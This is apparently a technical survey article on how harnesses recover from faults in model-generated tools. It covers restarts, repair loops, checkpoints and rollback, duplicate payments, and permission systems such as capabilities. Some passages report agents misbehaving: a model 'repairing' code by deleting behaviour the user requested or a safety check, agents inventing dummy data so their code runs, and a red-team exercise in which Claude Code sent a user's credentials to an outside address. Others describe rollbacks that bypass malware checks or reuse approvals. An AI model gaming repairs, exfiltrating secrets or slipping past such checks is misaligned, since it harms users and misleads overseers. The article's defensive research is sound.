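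Most of the injected faults disturbed a working application, so a restart returned it to code that worked. A test with memory leaks was closer to running faulty generated code, because the leaks continued after each restart. The system microrebooted components whenever memory ran low, and 1,383 requests failed in 30 minutes, compared with 11,915 when it restarted the whole process. Similarly, if the harness restarted the leaking scan function after every thousand scans, the function might get through a folder of ten thousand without anyone fixing the leak.

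Microreboots can also fail to release resources. In an example that Candea and colleagues admit is contrived, one component opened its own database connection, locked some data and shared the connection with another component. After a microreboot of the first component, the lock remained. The example breaks the programming conventions of the platform they used. Code written by a model may also break conventions that recovery depends on.

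Restarting a small generated tool takes little time or compute, so the third premise largely holds. It matters less than it did in 2004, when an engineer had to read logs while customers waited, because a model can now read an error message and propose a fix within seconds. Restarting still takes less time and compute than diagnosis, but if the bug is a Bohrbug, restarting won't stop the failure from recurring.

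### Four responses to a failed tool

When a generated tool fails, a harness can respond in four ways. It can run the same code again or restart it from a clean state. It can ask the model for a new version based on the original request. Or it can show the model the failed code, usually with the error message, and ask for a patch.

| Fault | Same code again | Same code, clean state | New version | Patch |
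|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network is down for a moment | Cures it | Cures it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, and may add a bug |
| The scan function leaks memory | No effect | Helps until memory runs out again | May cure it | May cure it |
| The amount reader crashes on "1.250,00 EUR" | No effect | No effect | May cure it | May cure it |
| The amount reader returns 1.25 for "1.250,00" | No effect | No effect | May cure it, if something detects the error | May cure it, if something detects the error |
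| The model misread the request | No effect | No effect | Cures it only if the model reads the request differently | Likely to keep the misreading |

Restarting and retrying leave the code as it is, so neither removes a Bohrbug, a bug that recurs whenever the same conditions do. Patching or rewriting the code can remove it, but both replace code that has at least run before with code that hasn't. A rewrite may return results in a format that other tools don't expect. A patch is more likely to keep the format, but it is also more likely to keep any wrong assumptions in the old code.

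If the tool has already sent a payment, running it again may send a second one.

Armstrong's supervisor recovers from faults by following a policy that a programmer wrote and tested in advance. When a model writes a new version or a patch instead, that code needs the same checks as the code it replaces, because it is also generated.

### Wactorz: supervised programs written by a model

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) combines restarts with patches in a system for homes, laboratories and factories, where a program may have to monitor a camera or a power meter for months. A user types a request, a language model writes a Python program for each step, and the system starts the programs without interrupting those already running. In the paper, "agent" means one of these generated programs, which runs as a supervised process and exchanges messages with the others.

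Before a program runs, a validator checks its source and blocks shell commands, file deletion and the evaluation of text as code. Another step corrects a mistake that models often make with Python's asynchronous functions. The program's main function runs under time limits.

If a running program keeps raising errors, the system sends the program's code and the error trace to the model and asks for a patch. It saves the patched version, so later restarts use it. If a program crashes, the supervisor restarts it under one_for_one, and the program reloads its saved data.

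An OTP supervisor stops restarting programs when restarts exceed its limit, but the Wactorz supervisor never stops. After repeated crashes it waits longer before each restart, from minutes at first to as long as an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that an outage usually ends, and that a program the system had stopped restarting would stay down until somebody noticed. This works well for Heisenbugs and lost connections, but a program with a Bohrbug that the model can't fix will crash about once an hour indefinitely.

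The one exception is code that fails to compile. A separate monitor, which also restarts programs that are in trouble, reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the code. The same code would fail to compile every time, so the system can identify the fault as a Bohrbug with certainty.

Wactorz also stores its list of generated programs on disk and restarts them all after a reboot, so it keeps added tools that could be lost under an OTP supervisor.

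The demonstration is a single unedited run with Claude Sonnet 5. From one request, the system builds a program that detects people through a laptop's camera and another that turns on a lamp. The user then asks for a third program that counts the detections, saves the total, and divides by zero once the count reaches 10. At 10, the program raises three errors in four seconds. The model patches it, and the count continues to 10, 11 and 12 without starting again from zero. The lamp works throughout. The user then moves the counter to a Raspberry Pi, where it continues from the same total. The run takes less than four minutes and costs $0.13 in model usage.

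A restart alone would not have helped, because the supervisor would have reloaded the saved count, which was already 10, and the program would have tried to divide by zero again. The patch fixed the crash and kept the count. Resetting the count might also have stopped the errors for a while, but it would have discarded the data the program existed to collect.

The patch also removed the division, which was absurd but which the user had explicitly asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that a repair restores a program's ability to run, and that the operator has to judge whether it still does what was asked. This could be serious with a more realistic request. If a payment script stops with an error whenever an invoice has no purchase order, a model could "repair" it by removing the check.

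All programs in a Wactorz process have the same privileges and aren't isolated from each other. The validator misses forbidden operations that it can't trace and anything harmful that a permitted library can do, so it doesn't replace isolation. For stronger separation, an operator can put model-written programs on a sandbox node. In the setup for Docker Compose, a tool that runs several containers together, this node is a container that has none of the main machine's passwords or keys and can reach only the message broker.

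The main process also uses cooperative scheduling, so a generated program that never yields would probably block everything else in that process, including the supervisor, despite the program's time limit.

The planted fault was easy to find because Python reports a division by zero immediately and gives the line number. A counter that counted everyone twice would have raised no error. Kasnesis and colleagues report no systematic measurements of how often repairs succeed and leave that to future work. They still conclude that classical supervision makes model-written code safe enough to run unattended, but a single run with one fault that raised an error can't establish that.

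### How success changes with each attempt

Other researchers have measured repair on its own, mostly with small programming problems. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem. After a failure, the model received its previous code and the error message. The table shows the share of 164 Python problems that four of the models had solved after each attempt.

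| Model | First attempt | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

Every model improved, and the first repair helped most. The weakest model eventually fixed about 30% of the problems it had failed at first, and the best fixed about 73%. These models are far behind those of late 2026, and the problems are easy, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

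Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of cases where the program ran and produced a wrong answer. The 45% figure depends on tests that someone else had written, because without them the model would have had no reason to attempt a repair. A repair counted as successful if the program passed those same tests, so a repaired program could still be wrong on other inputs.

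Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the falling returns with a formula:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the rate at which it falls. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was about 0.46, which gives a half-life of 1.5 attempts and leaves a quarter of the initial effectiveness after three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33, which gives a half-life of about half an attempt. The formula fitted 14 of 18 models well or very well. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

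That pattern doesn't hold for every task. *More with Less* (2026) tested three models on translating scientific programs from OpenMP to SYCL, two ways of writing code that runs in parallel. None solved more than 12.5% of the tasks at first. After up to nine repairs, they had solved 79.2%, 58.3% and 75.0%, and the success rate was still rising in later rounds. The translations may have contained more separate errors, each visible only after the model had fixed the one before.

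Counting attempts can also overstate how much an agent repairs. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), an agent that ran fluid simulations solved 0.9% of 110 cases when it could call the simulation software once, and 71.8% with two calls. Most cases need at least two calls even if nothing goes wrong, one to build the grid and one to run the simulation, so the increase can't all be credited to repair. Success rose to 77.3% with three calls, 90.0% with five and 96.4% with ten, but some of those later calls were also ordinary steps in more complex cases.

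A fixed limit of two or three repairs would therefore have suited Arimbur's problems and stopped many of the translations too early.

### A new version or a patch

A model that succeeds after several repairs might have done just as well by starting again, so its success doesn't prove that the repairs were useful. Verma (2026) tested this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 small problems. After a failure, each model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. It received the original request alone, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the test results, or the program and test results with an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting the code.

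| Model size (parameters) | Original request only | Failed program | Program and test results | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Starting again worked best for the two smaller models. The smallest solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt. Repair with test results added 12.2 percentage points and starting again added 18.3, so showing the model its mistake made it do worse than it did by starting again. For the largest model, the differences between starting again and the other conditions were too small to be significant.

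Verma's explanation is that a model shown its failed program stays too close to it. Models returned a nearly identical program in 33 to 68% of retries when they saw the failed one, compared with 2 to 14% when they saw only the request. This hurts stronger models less because their first attempt is usually a better starting point. Showing the test results made no measurable difference compared with only telling the model that its program was wrong.

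Arimbur also compared repairs with fresh attempts, and the results fit this explanation. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fresh attempts solved slightly more problems than repairs (79.9% against 76.8%). Two stronger models did better with repairs, and one did equally well either way.

The two papers differ on the cost of fresh attempts. In Verma's tests, fresh attempts used the fewest tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In Arimbur's, they used more tokens than repairs for all four models, and about twice as many for two of them. Part of the difference is probably that Verma stopped as soon as a program passed, while Arimbur generated five fresh programs for every problem. A harness that could test each version would have no reason to keep generating programs after one passed.

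Neither comparison used a large saved tool that other tools depend on. Replacing such a tool could disrupt more than patching it would, even if the replacement and the patch passed the same tests.

### Repairs that waste money or do damage

A model can nearly always produce a patch, so having one is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) tested an agent on 60 faults in servers that give agents access to tools. The agent fixed 34 on the first try and produced a patch in 24 of the 26 failures. It fixed 32 of the 48 faults that tests of the running server could check, but only 2 of the 12 in configuration and packaging.

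A changed error message doesn't prove progress either. In *RELAY*, some of the automatic repair rules exposed a different failure 575 times without ever getting a program to build. An agent that treated each new message as progress could keep making failed repairs for a long time. In a small example that Arimbur found, one model's successive versions gave a wrong answer, then a name error, then two more wrong answers, and finally ran out of time.

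Such attempts can use many tokens. Three models tried to repair 57 builds that *RELAY*'s rules had failed to repair, and they restored 16, 14 and 10 of them. Counting failed attempts, the models used 16.5, 24.3 and 23.2 million tokens respectively, or between 1 and 2.3 million for each restored build.

In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) allowed their agent up to five self-corrections, because preliminary tests had shown that more rarely helped and cost much more. In 219 trials of each of three stages, the agent succeeded 58%, 88% and 74% of the time. In 23 of the 175 failures, the main problem was that the model had created dummy data. Code that uses invented data may run without an error, so a loop that repairs only crashes would accept it.

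A repair can also break something that worked. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied programs that agents had written for one environment and that failed because the environment changed. Repairs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seldom harmed the original behaviour, but repairs by open models often did. Repairs also didn't help programs handle changes other than the one that had broken them. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, programs got 47% of days right under such changes before the repair and 48% after it.

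Repair often worked well, though, for the change that had caused the failure. In the video game Seaquest, three changes to the game caused 102 of the 107 failures. The affected programs had fallen to 1%, 2% and 14% of their original performance, and after repair they reached at least 68%, 94% and 73%. A bare alert that something was wrong led to about as much improvement as a detailed runtime report. Once prompted to try, the agent also repaired failures that the programs' own checks had missed about as well as those the checks had caught.

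## State and outside effects that a restart leaves behind

If the invoice agent's payment script crashes halfway through a batch, it loses anything it kept only in memory, such as its position in the list of invoices. A restart reloads saved data, including the wrong €1.25 in the database. It does not undo outside effects, such as payments that have already reached the bank.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a program, and a rollback returns the program to that state. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the fault recovers the lost memory and replaces the wrong amount with older data, but it also discards any good work done since the checkpoint.

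Outside effects need other methods. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as asking for a refund after paying a supplier twice. It doesn't erase the first action, and the supplier may refuse. An idempotency key prevents some duplicate actions. The sender attaches a unique reference to a request, and if a second request arrives with the same reference, the receiver returns the first result without acting again.

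Little research on agents deals with undoing what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state from one task to the next. Most of the effort went into storing and retrieving that state, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### What a checkpoint has to include

Some agent software saves only the conversation between the model and its tools, and some also saves the project's files. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough to recover from a crash. For each benchmark, they chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve and replayed the recorded runs, crashing each sandbox once at a random point and then recovering it. The table shows how often the tasks still ended correctly.

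| What recovery restored | Claude Code, terminal tasks | iFlow, terminal tasks | SWE-agent, code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Files and processes, using Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough for the code repairs because the benchmark scores only the final patch. The terminal tasks often depend on a program that the agent has left running, and restoring files does not bring that program back.

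A capable model can sometimes rebuild what is missing, but it can also make things worse. In a smaller test with 50 terminal tasks, restoring only the conversation worked in 6% of replayed runs and 28% of runs with a live model. Restoring the files too worked in 48% of replayed runs but only 34% of runs with a live model. The agent sometimes noticed that something was missing, and its attempts to fix this disrupted the run further.

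Saving everything after every turn also gave correct recovery, but with 96 sandboxes on one machine it made some tasks take 3.78 times as long. Crab avoids most of this work by monitoring the operating system to detect what each turn changed. It ignores most temporary changes, such as a process that has already ended. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. Crab could not have identified these turns from tool names alone, because about 60% of the calls in the terminal tasks were shell commands, which can do almost anything. In 2,063 hand-labelled turns, Crab missed no change that mattered.

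Crab saves state while the agent waits for the model, and it holds back the model's response until the checkpoint is complete. Even with one crash per task, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or checkpoints. Tasks restarted from scratch took up to 67% longer.

### Faster rollbacks, and better use of them

Some agents try several approaches to a problem and go back whenever one fails, so they restore checkpoints often. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that each step of such a search changed only about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files, so its system saves only the changes. At each checkpoint, the system freezes the current layer of file changes, starts a new layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process. To go back, it switches layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

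A DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because it runs while the agent waits for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds in the same tests for two sandboxes that restore whole virtual machines. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen process to save memory, it can restore from a stored image in about 9 milliseconds.

DeltaBox restores files and memory together because a mismatch between them causes new errors. If only the files are restored, a running program may rely on contents that no longer exist. DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task's repository, so a faulty tool that an agent stored elsewhere in the sandbox would remain after a rollback. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that also saves both files and memory, for agents in ordinary containers.

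Restoring an old state may also lead the model to repeat the same mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose an earlier checkpoint and carry back a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The system restores the conversation and the workspace files. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks when it could only continue, and on 87.8% when it could go back.

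All the parts seem necessary. Success was only 51.2% without the note and 43.9% without restoring the files, both worse than never going back. It was 65.9% when the files were restored but the failed attempt stayed in the conversation.

Returning to the point just before a mistake can work better than starting again. In one task, an agent had to repair a library and catalogue a set of images, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the originals exactly. An agent that started again recovered them but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed 26 times. AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

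These tests gave the agent an unusual amount of help. After each failed submission, it received a description of the first requirement it had missed. An agent with a silent fault may have no such reason to go back.

### Messages that a rollback cannot recall

If one computer in a cooperating group rolls back to a state from before it sent a message, the receiver can roll back too, which makes the group consistent again. But a bank, a printer or a person reading an email can't roll back, and this limit is much older than language models.

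Researchers call this the output-commit problem. The usual solution is to delay each outgoing message until the system has saved enough to recover the state from which it was sent. After a crash, the system can return to that state, so it never has to retract the message. Some systems save the program's inputs and rerun the program on them after a crash. The program then produces the same message again, and a receiver that checks reference numbers can ignore the copy.

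*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model breaks that last step. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The software saves a checkpoint, and the agent then creates a unique reference number and completes the transfer. When the agent next contacts a service that confirms receipts, a malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent makes the transfer again, but the model writes a different reference number. The bank has no record of that number, so it accepts the second payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

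The bank's protection worked as designed, but it depended on the caller sending the same number twice. The agent's only record of the first number was in the history that the rollback removed. Always choosing the model's most likely output doesn't reliably reproduce the number, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code running a Qwen model and with simulated services. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did. The test was small and used only one model, but the result is unsurprising because the cause is clear. In the paper, Bob controls the confirmation service and causes the crash on purpose, but an ordinary bug in that service would have the same effect.

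Rollback can also restore permissions that the agent has already used. If a manager gives the agent a single-use approval, the agent uses it, and someone then restores a checkpoint from before that use, the agent has the approval again and no record of using it. In the tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

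### Twelve frameworks and a proposed log

Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or inconsistent effects from 12 widely used agent frameworks. They list at least 45 reports, ranging from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to eight or more for LangGraph. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that going back to an earlier state does not undo outside effects. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

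The reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often. The reported failures have several causes, and in some of them a tool ran twice after a user approved it, with no checkpoint involved.

The paper proposes a log of irreversible actions, kept where the agent's tool calls leave the harness. Each entry would record the tool, its arguments and the branch of the agent's history in which the call occurred. After a rollback, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would receive the recorded reply and the call would not run. For example, a repeated request to pay Bob $500 would not send the money again, even if the reference number were different. If the recipient were different, the system would block the call until the agent explicitly started a new branch. The system would also warn the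 agent before the agent reused an approval.

The researchers have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could mislead it. Intent can be hard to judge from the arguments alone. For example, if the user wanted to send Bob another $500 after the rollback, the request might look like a repeat.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

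A crash can also make the log inaccurate. If the harness records a payment after making it, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no entry. Recording the payment first can instead leave an entry for a payment that never happened. Retrying after such a crash could pay the supplier twice, and not retrying could leave the supplier unpaid.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that makes this uncertainty explicit. Before contacting an outside service, the system stores a record of the intended action and, in the same database transaction, reserves any limited permission the action will use. It then checks the permission again, sends the request, and records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. What it does after a crash depends on which of these steps it had reached.

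| Point of the crash | What the system can conclude | What it does after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Before it stored the intention | It sent nothing | Nothing to resolve |
| After it stored the intention, with proof that sending had not begun | It sent nothing | Abandons the action and releases the permission |
| After sending may have begun | The action may have taken effect | Marks the outcome unknown and does not repeat the action |

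The last rule applies even when the service never replied. A bank can complete a payment and lose its connection before confirming it, so a missing reply doesn't show that the payment failed. The system may request a receipt from the service if a programmer has set up a way to do so. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and a longer task that depends on it can stop and signal that it needs attention. An idempotency key would help because the bank could use it to look up the payment.

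Restoring a checkpoint in Agent libOS doesn't remove the record of past outside effects. In the bank example, the first transfer would therefore still be on record after the rollback. But Zhang does not claim that every action happens exactly once. The method avoids blind repeats, and in return somebody may have to check the bank statement while the supplier waits. It also needs the outside service to behave as its programmer described, and it does nothing for actions that bypass the system. (Agent libOS also limits which actions an agent may take, a separate function from this record.)

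### Holding effects back until the work is checked

Another approach is to delay outside effects for as long as possible. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end it checks the whole task, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. If the invoice agent noticed a wrong amount before that point, the rollback would cancel the payment too, because the bank would not yet have received it.

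Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that separate checks miss. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the log.

The researchers tested 45 workflows that contained such a risk. Ordinary execution let a forbidden effect through in all 45. Protections modelled on existing defences blocked such effects in 14, and Cordon blocked them in all 45. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. All 15 checks that work could resume correctly passed, though they covered only five scripted sequences.

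A payment can stay in an outbox until the evening, but some effects can't wait, such as a request for today's exchange rate when the next step needs the answer. The final check can also pass a wrong value. For example, an incorrect payment of €1.25 might break no rule if it goes to the right supplier and the agent has permission to make it. After releasing an effect, Cordon can only keep the records that a later audit or compensation would need. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper about the rules for resuming interrupted work, mentions a separate system called SagaLLM that adds compensation.

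The four systems differ more in what they cover than in their speed. The measurements come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | What it restores | Main measurement | Effects outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Conversation and workspace files | 87.8% of tasks solved, against 62.2% without going back | Cannot undo them; does not repeat those from before the checkpoint |
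| DeltaBox | Files in the task's repository and process memory | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore | Cannot undo them; leaves this to the outside service |
| Crab | The sandbox's files and processes | At most 1.9% more task time, including one crash | Avoids repeating completed turns, but may repeat an unfinished command |
| Cordon | Local changes made during one task | 4.17 ms for a median rollback | Holds them back until the final check |

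AgentRewind takes the steps before the checkpoint from its records instead of running them again. But the agent writes new steps to replace the ones it abandoned, and if the abandoned steps included a payment, the new ones may repeat it.

Crab has a similar gap when the agent runs outside the sandbox. If the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores it and issues the command again. This is safe for a command that only changes files, because the restore removes its partial changes, but a command that had already sent a payment would send another.

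### Undoing changes to the agent's own harness

An agent that edits its own harness may need to undo one change weeks later. A full rollback would also discard all the work the agent has done since. An undo procedure for that one change would keep that work, but it can be surprisingly hard to write.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the settings contain only 60, so the system can restore the old value only if it recorded 30 beforehand. If the setting did not exist before the change, undoing the change means deleting the setting. Changes to an ordered list of components are even harder to undo, because the system must also restore the order.

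EvoUndo requires an undo procedure before it accepts a change. It applies the change to many versions of the harness, undoes it, and compares the result with the original. The procedure must work in at least 19 of 20 hidden versions in each of two groups, one of which contains unfamiliar structures.

A model produced one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 122 did not improve the agent, 281 improved it and could be undone reliably, and 197 improved it but failed the recovery check. A developer who tested only whether the agent had improved would have accepted all 197.

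Much of the difficulty came from the limited set of operations for undoing changes. The basic set covered settings, prompts, tools and request routing. With only these operations, a program that had access to the correct original states could undo 48 of the 197 changes. Adding operations for files, network connections, event handlers and ordered components allowed the same program to undo 191.

The model also lacked detail about its mistakes. With the basic operations and a general description of what had gone wrong, it repaired none of the 48 changes. When it also received the exact differences that its procedure had left behind, it repaired 38. The larger set of operations was enough by itself for the model to repair 142 of the 143 changes that needed it.

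These tests undid each change immediately. They show that a procedure can reverse a change across many starting conditions, but they are weaker evidence that it can reverse a change that later changes rely on. EvoUndo also covers only the parts of the harness that its designers modelled.

### Correct restoration and safe continuation

A system can restore every saved item exactly and still continue unsafely. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a restored agent may combine states from different times, a combination that could never have occurred in an uninterrupted run. The paper identifies five ways this happens, and the table gives examples of them for the invoice agent.

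| Problem after a rollback | Example |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | The files return, but the scan reader that was running does not |
| Restored parts come from different times | The amounts return to Monday's version, with a note that someone checked Tuesday's |
| The outside world has changed | The supplier has closed the bank account in the checkpoint |
| The model decides differently the second time | The payment gets a new reference number |
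| The system did not record an outside effect | The agent repeats a payment it has already made |

The second problem can make the result of a valid safety check false. In the paper's example, a coding agent removes malicious software from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. A rollback then restores the files from before the removal but keeps the scan record. The agent may release the malicious version as verified, although nobody has tampered with the checkpoint or the scan result. At least one widely used coding agent, Cline, lets users restore files and task history separately.

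Wu and colleagues replayed 347 tasks on each of five systems and found that such failures were common, though the type depended on what each system restored. They also demonstrated security failures in three existing products: one bypassed a malware check, one forwarded mail without permission, and one paid twice. All five problems can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can try to trigger a rollback at a useful moment. A faithful restore also brings back any hostile content in the saved state.

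One response is to check a rollback before allowing it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to consider another. The restored files have no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well.

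Their checker relies on a record that the agent can't change. The record includes past authorisations and which calls refer to the same action, so a restored request for approval reuses the approval already given. Before a rollback, the checker either finds every way to finish the task without breaking a rule or losing a result that is still required, or proves that none exists.

The checker needs the links between calls and actions, because two records can contain the same calls and authorisations and still require opposite answers if "approve the purchase" refers to the old purchase in one and a new purchase in the other. It also needs a list of the task's possible calls, their order and the task's acceptable results. That information is available for a school's purchasing procedure, but may not be for a task in which the agent invents its tools as it goes.

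## Authority: what generated code may affect

A harness also needs a way to stop payments that a tool should never make, which isolation alone doesn't provide. A payment script running in a virtual machine must still reach the bank to do its job, and it can send any request the bank will accept. The operator has to separately set the script's authority, meaning what it may affect.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

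Most programs run with ambient authority, meaning they can use every permission of the account that started them without specifying which one they are relying on. Suppose the invoice agent writes a tool that saves a text copy of each invoice in an archive folder. If the tool runs as an ordinary process on an accountant's computer, it can also read the accountant's email and overwrite the company's accounting records, so one mistake in a file path could do serious damage.

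The agent itself often has ambient authority too. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude had the employee's access, so it could read the employee's cloud credentials, and in 24 of 25 attempts it sent them to an outside address. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have prevented this.

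The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The archiving tool needs to read one folder and create files in another. If it has no other permissions, a wrong path leads to an error message and the accounts stay intact.

Least privilege therefore turns some silent faults into visible ones. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents cope better with a refusal than with partial data, so this helps the agent as well as the supervisor. But least privilege does nothing about mistakes within the permitted area, so the tool can still save the wrong text in a folder it is allowed to write to.

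### The confused deputy

A program can also have the right permissions and use them for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, and the records were lost.

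Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

The archiving tool could fail in the same way. Suppose it names each copy after the invoice's reference and keeps an index of all the copies in the same folder. If an invoice arrives with the reference "index", the tool overwrites its index with the text of that invoice. The tool has permission to write both files, so the operating system doesn't block the overwrite. The supplier may have caused this by accident or on purpose.

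Checking file names is a poor solution. At Tymshare, a check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, and a ban on the whole directory would have blocked customers who had a right to use it. The company added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With generated code, the model would also have to foresee the problem and write the check.

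Hardy's solution is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability both identifies the object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on.

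University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this in Unix. A small launcher program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, which can't gain access to other files by guessing their numbers. A harness could give the archiving tool its open index and one new, empty file for each invoice. The tool would then no longer turn invoice text into file names. It could still mix up the two open files, but an odd reference number would not cause that.

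An entire agent can be a confused deputy. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that uses its own account, which has broad permissions, to carry out requests from users who have fewer. An employee who may view invoices but not pay them could then have the agent pay one. In the proposed design, each request carries the identities of both the user and the agent, and the service allows only what both may do.

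### The permission rule in Agent libOS

Zhang's Agent libOS, the system that marks the outcome of an interrupted payment as unknown, also has a permission system for agents that write their own tools. Its central principle is that a new tool gives an agent another action to request but does not change what the agent is authorised to affect. In many harnesses, by contrast, an agent is permitted to use any tool in its list, so an agent that adds tools can add to its own authority.

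Each operation must meet six conditions. In slightly simplified notation, with p for the process that makes the request, r for the requested operation and ∧ for "and", the rule is

allowed(p, r) = live(p) ∧ capability(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

The table explains each term, using the archiving tool as an example.

| Term | Condition | A request that would fail |
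|---|---|---|
| live | The process is still active | The tool asks to write after its process has ended |
| capability | The process has permission for this operation on this resource | The tool tries to write in the payments folder |
| ceiling | The operation falls within the current task | The process may write to the archive, but the current task is only to search it |
| policyOrHuman | A fixed rule allows the operation, or a person approves it | The tool wants to replace an existing file, and the user refuses |
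| budget | The process has enough of its allowance left | The tool has already written as much data as its process may write |
| primitive | The operation goes through one of the system's own checked functions | The tool tries to reach the disk directly |

No condition can make up for another. A person's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and a large budget doesn't authorise anything. A ceiling restricts later grants of permission only if the operator has written one for the task.

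The last condition determines where the checks go. Many harnesses put a check in the wrapper around each tool, but a new tool may come with a new wrapper or none. Agent libOS puts the checks in the functions that open files or contact services, which stay the same however many tools the agent writes.

Zhang's capabilities are less strict than Hardy's in one respect. A tool still names a file, and the system then looks for a capability that covers it. If the archiving tool's process is allowed to write anywhere in the archive folder, an invoice with the reference "index" could probably still make the tool overwrite the index.

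### From a new tool to a written file

Suppose the invoice agent writes its archiving tool under Agent libOS. It submits the TypeScript code with a description of the inputs and some tests. The system checks the code's size and the libraries it imports, then runs the tests in a sandbox. If everything passes, the system adds the tool to the list for that process only. The agent can now request the new tool, but its authority over existing files has not changed.

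When the agent calls the tool, the system runs it in Deno, a program for running TypeScript, with all of Deno's permissions turned off. The tool can't open files, use the network or start other programs. It can only send Agent libOS a message requesting an operation, such as writing the text of invoice 2041 to the archive.

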